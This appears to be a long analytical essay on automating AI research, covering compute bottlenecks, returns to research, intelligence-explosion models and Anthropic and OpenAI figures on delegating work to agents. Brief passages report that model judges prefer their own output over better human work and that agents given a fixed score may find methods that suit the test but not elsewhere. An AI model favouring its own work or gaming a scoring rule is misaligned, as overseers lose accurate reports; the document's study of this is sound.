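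A developer can also make copies differ on purpose, by giving them different instructions or further training. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain. Specialisation already helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which set AI agents to speed up programs that run on AI chips. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced programs with running times 2% to 28% shorter than agents that explored independently. They also beat agents that shared experience without specialising, by 1% to 34%. So on at least one task, sharing without specialising must have been worse than not sharing at all. One likely reason is that agents that read one another's results can settle on the same idea too early.

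Sharing knowledge is nevertheless the copies' greatest advantage over people. A new copy can start with everything the others know and read their code and experiment logs. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could pool what they learn separately, and so pick up missing skills much faster than a person could. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but stresses that there would still be a limit. According to a forum post on his work, better memory and continual learning would mostly solve the coordination problem, leaving the order of experiments as the main constraint.

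Planned Obsolescence estimates that chips that could run ten million AI researchers at human speed could instead run 100,000 at a hundred times that speed. The smaller group would be easier to coordinate, and each researcher would finish a long chain of reasoning sooner. They would still have to wait for their experiments, which would also use chips that could otherwise run more researchers.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a scientist

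Even if twenty million copies did twenty million times the work of one, human scientists could still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain why two countries gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI on a rented chip can complete ten data analyses or four reviews of other people's papers, while a scientist can complete one analysis or one review. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a review it could do 2.5 analyses, while the scientist could do only one. If the scientist spends an hour on a review the AI would otherwise have done, that frees a quarter of an hour on the chip, enough for 2.5 more analyses.

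The principle gives the scientist something useful to do, but it does not guarantee a good wage. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, the quarter of an hour of chip time costs $1, so the company has no reason to pay the scientist more than $1 for the hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out this ceiling for a whole economy. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without limit. When computers do the same work as a person, the person's wage is

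wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing that would replace the worker

He also explains why people would not keep some essential part of the work to themselves, even though comparative advantage might suggest they would. If only people did that part, their limited labour would hold back the whole economy, so it would eventually be worth using computing for it too. People may continue doing it alongside machines, but their labour would no longer be scarce. Other work might remain entirely human, such as hospitality or live performance, where a fixed supply does not hold back growth. People's pay would still be below the cost of replacing them.

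At recent prices, the ceiling on human pay for computer-based research would be very low. According to Epoch AI, an hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 can do the same task for $1 to $10, at $10 per million tokens. At that price, Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens per researcher-day would cost $5. An employer who could get identical work for $5 a day would pay a human researcher no more than that.

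But $10 per million tokens is the price while AI cannot yet replace researchers. If it could, companies would want far more copies than the chips could run, and the price of computing would rise. The table shows the highest daily wage for a researcher at different prices.

| Price per million tokens | 500,000 tokens per researcher-day | 5 million tokens per researcher-day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $50 |
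| $100 | $50 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $5,000 |

Scarce chips therefore protect wages, and so does work that takes a lot of computing to automate. This may favour scientists who work with their hands. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's equations with the old observation that mathematics is relatively easy to automate and handling objects is hard. If automating essential physical work takes enough computing, people could keep doing it for a very long time. Mathematicians' wages could then collapse while laboratory technicians' wages rose.

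If chips are scarce on the way to that point, Restrepo finds that scientists move gradually from one task to the next as computing becomes cheap enough to take over each of them. If chips are plentiful but AI still lacks some abilities, the people who do the last tasks AI cannot do may earn a large premium, which they lose all at once when a new model can do those tasks.

Restrepo is fairly optimistic about workers as a group. He argues that if computing and labour were the only scarce inputs, total wages could not fall below their pre-AI level, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work as before. He accepts that this argument fails if other inputs are also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, but he thinks AI would also help expand their supply. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers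 would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas they ask how workers would fare starting from today's partial automation. Wages have tended to fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job, which for a scientist are the parts that require years of training.

They also doubt that replacement would come quickly. They cite a study which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of a given level of performance from language models has lately fallen much faster.

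Cheap replacements need not lead to dismissals straight away. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people in their jobs. But the company would depend on its human researchers much less once AI could do every research task. In Restrepo's model of science, human and machine effort would then add together, so if each of the company's 2,000 human researchers did as much as one of its twenty million copies, dismissing them all would reduce its research effort by 0.01%. In Cotra's terms, the company would be far beyond parity but not yet at supremacy, because each person would still save it a little computing. If one essential task still needed a person, however, those 2,000 people would limit the pace of research.

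## Thirty fast copies of each AI researcher, and the limit set by computing power

An AI company that had automated every task would still have to wait for its experiments. Researchers test most ideas for better AI by training a model and measuring how well it performs, which takes computing power and time. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how much this would slow an automated company.

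The five researchers imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each of the company's employees. Each copy had that employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the recent rate, and the copies ran on extra chips. Each researcher first considered one of their own past projects, then how much sooner the company would make three, ten and thirty years of normal progress. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty.

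These are modest speed-ups for so much labour. If the pace of progress depends on labour raised to some power λ (lambda), then

speed-up = 900<sup>λ</sup>

A speed-up of 2 gives λ = ln 2 / ln 900, or 0.10, and a speed-up of 20 gives 0.44. Each doubling of labour would therefore speed up progress by only 7% to 36%.

The figures slightly understate labour's effect on software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, because in the scenario only software speeds up, while growth in computing power adds as much to progress as before. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power. If so, software would have to improve 3 to 39 times as fast to produce the overall speed-ups the researchers guessed, and λ would be between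 0.16 and 0.54.

Most of the five named computing power as the main bottleneck. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Others saw ways to learn more from the same chips. Copies could watch every run, stop the unpromising ones early and avoid subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question. They could also run many more small experiments, since most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code. But small experiments can mislead. For example, training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3.

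Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress, which makes their modest guesses more striking.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a company that wants to keep costs down will use about 2% more computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use about 0.5% more. If σ is zero, it will not change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power.

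Computing power and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power, if the two inputs count equally at the start.

| σ | Speed-up with 900 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | no limit |
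| 2.58 | about 300 | no limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 corresponds to the harmonic average that Benjamin Jones considers typical of research. The interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 correspond to values of σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, so the interviewees in effect treated computing power and labour as complements.

Limited computing power could still allow a large speed-up. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months.

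Computing power per AI researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither input has become worthless for lack of the other. This is some evidence against very low values, but it is weaker if experiments have to grow along with AI models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected figures on staff, wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power each company used. If companies keep their costs down, then

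ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope was 2.58, which would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the company can run:

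experiments = x × research compute / compute used to train the main models

Here x accounts for what can be learned from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

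Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. The two models lead to different interpretations of this change. If companies were buying computing power, its price had fallen, and they bought so much more that its share of spending rose, as happens when buyers can substitute one input for another. If they were buying large experiments, the price had risen faster than wages because AI models had grown so much. The companies paid anyway, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments.

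The data are too weak to choose between the models, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train the main AI models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which the final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Any change would most distort the estimate based on experiments.

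More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in that model, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and main training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help by raising x. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve the method.

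An experiment could answer the question more directly. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

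### When AI research feeds on itself

The 900-fold increase discussed in the interviews was a single jump. In practice, better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Progress keeps accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. The usual model, borrowed from economics, is

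dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the speed at which software improves. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many copies on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β+λ</sup>

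Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

Each doubling of total research effort then yields more than one doubling of software quality. If it yielded exactly one, software would improve at a steady exponential rate, and if it yielded less than one, growth would slow.

The derivation treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. If better software instead makes each AI researcher more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in ability is equivalent to a proportional increase in staff, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

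Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms of 2017 matched the results of the best 2012 algorithms with an eighteenth of the computing power, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that in several areas of computing, software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

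Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, their 90% interval for r is 0.38 to 2.71. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on reductions in the computing power needed to run models rather than to train them.

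| Study | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

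Most of the central estimates are above 1, far higher than the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole US economy. But most of the ranges include values below 1, and the inputs are hard to measure. For example, counts of language papers leave out discoveries from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that became part of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

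The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but only small gains with a little. If the stock of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than these figures suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

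The computing power needed for experiments is a bigger obstacle to acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research money on computing and a third on people. If σ is 1, adding labour alone has a third of the effect of adding labour and computing together. Progress would then accelerate only if r/3 > 1, so r would have to exceed 3. All the central estimates in the table are well below that. For language models, r is 1.89, which makes r/3 equal to 0.63, so progress would slow down after automation.

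The same assumption fits the interviews well. If only a third of the weight is on labour, 900 times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of about 10, the cube root of 900.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software progress could accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas were the only constraint. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates across their three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

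Progress has to double in speed 3.32 times to become ten times as fast, and 3.32 / 0.39 is about 8.5 doublings of software quality. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

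The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In the interview scenario, a λ of 1.40 implies that progress would be about 14,000 times as fast, whereas the five researchers guessed 2 to 20 times.

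The choice of correction matters a lot. One option is to reduce both λ and β and keep r at 1.39, since the historical data determine r more precisely than they determine λ and β separately. Another is to reduce only λ and keep β unchanged.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months |
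| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | never |

With r fixed, duplicated effort only delays the acceleration. With β fixed, a λ of 1 is enough to prevent it.

### Uneven progress and linked fields

Several papers from 2026 drop the assumption that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much work each chip does on them. If AI gets better only at tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people slow down the rest. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

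Progress therefore accelerates only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough, and each has its own version of r. For efficiency, r is 1.07, as shown in the table. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli uses tests of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the part of this progress that comes from software gives an r of 3.45.

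Both numbers exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs over the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two numbers in 80% of the simulations, so too little AI labour is a likelier obstacle than tasks that AI cannot do. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that worried the interviewees most.

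Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, one that continues without any growth in human staff or training compute. They combine three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

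To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. The threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate, but they expect the effect of each point to keep growing. In a note for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

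An acceleration could also fade. By Amdahl's law, if two processes contribute equally to training costs and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some software is also already near its limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check, such as the speed of a program, and then stalls on harder ones, such as the design of a new kind of model.

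Better software also helps other fields, which can help AI in return. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what happens when abundant AI labour spreads through the economy and boosts both production and other technologies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper's theory shows that progress can accelerate across linked fields even when it would slow down in each field alone.

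A made-up example with two fields shows how. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises the speed of chip progress by 0.4%. Both effects are below 1%, so neither field could sustain an acceleration by itself. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either field speeds up progress in the other by 0.5%. Progress accelerates if the product of these two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two fields' shortfalls from 1, which are 0.3 for software and 0.6 for chips. Here 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.6 is 0.18, so the pair accelerates.

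Better AI also earns revenue that buys more chips. These wider loops could overcome a shortage of computing power, but they are slower. A company can use new software almost at once, but new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

### The time between rounds

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after about 19 months. Nobody in the debate expects software to become infinitely good, but the result shows how much the equations depend on the assumption of immediate feedback.

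In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) replaces the continuous process with separate rounds. In each round, AI builds a better AI, which then starts the next round. The length of a round is its "generation time". If that time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. AI could still improve faster than exponentially, because each round could bring a larger proportional gain than the last, but its capability would not approach infinity at a fixed date. Ord argues that for capability to do that, generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

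Ord illustrates the point with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each doubling took at least a month, speeds would eventually double once a month. They would then grow about 4,000-fold a year but remain finite.

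In AI research, training may be the longest unavoidable wait. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. By month 17 of their calculation, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. A three-month run would then span six doublings, so a model would be far behind the best known methods by the time its training ended. The AI researchers could keep making discoveries during the run, but only with the previous model.

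Eth and Davidson expect the shortage of computing power for experiments and the time that training takes to slow progress, but they see plausible ways around both. For example, if training became eight times as efficient, a 90-day run would take about 11 days. The new model would be no better than the old one, however, because the developer would have used the whole gain to shorten the run. To get a more capable model as well, the developer would have to accept a longer run.

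Developers can also improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools and instructions. One of Forethought's interviewees said that such further training uses little computing power and is limited by a shortage of skilled people, which copies would relieve. Another idea from the interviews was to organise many copies into a large institution, have it work on hard problems, and train the next model to imitate its combined output. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go, and Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum eventually.

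### What scarce computing means for researchers

A shortage of computing power would slow an automated company, but it would not make its human researchers more valuable. In the interview scenario, the original staff would supply about 1/900 of the research labour. If σ were 0.5, bringing them back would speed up progress by about one part in a million, which is less than the company would gain from a few extra chips.

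In this scenario, human researchers would have no advantage over their copies in choosing experiments, because each copy has all the skills of the person it replaces, including research taste. If AI lacked that taste, people could still contribute by choosing experiments better than it does. Cunningham and colleagues name a lack of "taste" as a reason why human labour might remain a bottleneck. Good choices matter more when experiments are scarce, and one interviewee suspected that a small share of experiments produces most of the value. Another thought that many researchers already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could do.

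## What Anthropic and OpenAI have handed over to their models

If human researchers become obsolete anywhere soon, it will probably be at AI companies, where most research happens on computers and staff use the newest models first. Public tests have become less useful for judging how close this is. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI does, though each company chose what to count and sometimes used its own AI to do the counting.

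### Most of the code

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to its *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

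Code output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The increase is also hard to reconcile with Claude writing 80% of the code. The remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer added in 2024, although engineers now type much less code themselves. This is partly because the 20% includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's own code that Anthropic's tracking misses.

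Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

A March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams avoids this problem because it covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. By Amdahl's law, if AI made coding eight times as fast and changed nothing else,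 coding would need to have taken up 86% of a researcher's time beforehand to produce a fourfold gain. So AI must also have sped up much of the other work, or the estimate is too high.

Faster coding has already made code review the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, so another copy of Claude now checks every change before it is merged. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai, which makes it a useful but incomplete extra check.

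### Work with little supervision

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction, as judged by another copy of Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure option causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

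A success rate covers only the tasks that people choose to hand over. Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, used a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if that 26% took no human time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times from this change alone. AI also speeds up the rest of the work, but people still have to take part in it.

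Claude does best when the goal is fixed and easy to check. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so this does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

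### A safety project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents ran a whole research project. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The score measured how much of a performance gap a method closed:

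share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering half the gap would mean reaching 70%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22 an hour. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours. The results are therefore a poor comparison of skill per hour, but they fairly illustrate how copying makes extra hours of work cheap.

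The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents given a clear score and hundreds of hours can find methods that suit the models and data in the test but work less well elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to test promising methods on large models, which takes much more computing power. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, in which more labour cannot replace large experiments, would apply to that step even if agents did all the others.

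### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran coding agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The August ratio is still far below the 10,000 AI researchers per person in the estimate based on OpenAI's chips.

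Token use grew much faster than anyone thinks research did. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The cost also shows that tokens convert only loosely into researchers. At the list price used earlier, Chan and colleagues' token count implied that a full day of an AI researcher's work would cost $5. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the agents still could not replace that person. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and part of the $2,400 reflects more expensive models.

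The October figure comes from the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. It also estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
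| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Success would rise even with the same models if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, while the table would understate the improvement if they delegated more ambitious tasks. In the September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

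Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. The time saved at a given success rate depends on how long people take to check the result. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a person three hours, someone checks the result, and a person redoes the task from scratch if the result is wrong. The table shows the average human time per task in this case.

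| Agent's success rate | 15-minute check | 1-hour check | 2-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 46% | 1.9 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 79% | 0.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its mistakes are easy to spot. If checking takes two hours, the same agent takes up more time than it saves. Running more copies doesn't change this unless they can also do the checking.

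OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Cotra defines parity as the point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the humans. A researcher who would give up at most 40% of the team to keep the agents thinks parity is still some way off.

If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. If each did the work of four, which is Anthropic's median estimate, researchers should be willing to give up 75% of their colleagues. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and such estimates depend heavily on the question. The OpenAI figure may also be too low, because few people like to imagine dismissing their colleagues.

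The same answers suggest how much computing power matters relative to staff. If losing 30% of computing power is as bad as losing 40% of staff, a 1% change in computing power has about 1.4 times the effect of a 1% change in staff. Computing power then has about 59% of the combined weight and staff 41%, not far from the two thirds and one third that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending.

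### Whether people still choose better

Both companies say that people still decide what to work on. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also makes up a minimal share of the tokens that its agents produce, though this is weak evidence by itself because a decision that occupies a team for months may take one page to write down. Anthropic calls research taste an area of human advantage "for now".

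Anthropic tested part of this advantage with records of real research sessions from January to March 2026. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took an unproductive detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed models only what had happened before that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

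Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate also holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers in more than half of all cases only if at least 68% of their decisions were poor. It could still be valuable as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck.

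Using Claude as a judge is another weakness. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that bias would inflate Anthropic's results. The 127 strong moments are somewhat reassuring because the judge usually favored the person in them, but they can't be used to measure any remaining bias.

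A better judge is hard to find, because experts often disagree about which research is worth doing. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models pick the more promising of two proposed AI safety experiments. Researchers who scored the proposals separately agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose after they discussed their scores and kept only the judgements they felt confident about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with its answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answers are opinions that researchers reached after discussions in which the models took no part.

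*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring results instead of opinions. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, models or people designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. This separates good choices from fast programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is roughly a tenfold rise by October 2026, so the best models were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December 2025.

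*TastyBench*, a forum post about measuring research taste in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. If the 2.3-fold advantage applied to all of a company's research, it would be like giving the company 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments, which would help a lot where chips are scarce.

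In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI graded six models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

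Both results can be right, because they test different parts of research. In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen the question, and the model can see from the results of each experiment whether its last guess was good. If it wasn't, the model can recover by running another experiment. Epoch AI's researchers also have to work out what is new, notice which of many results matters and decide when the work is good enough to publish. Running another experiment won't fix a report that emphasises the wrong finding. A person has to notice the problem, because a model that prefers its own work to something better is unlikely to.

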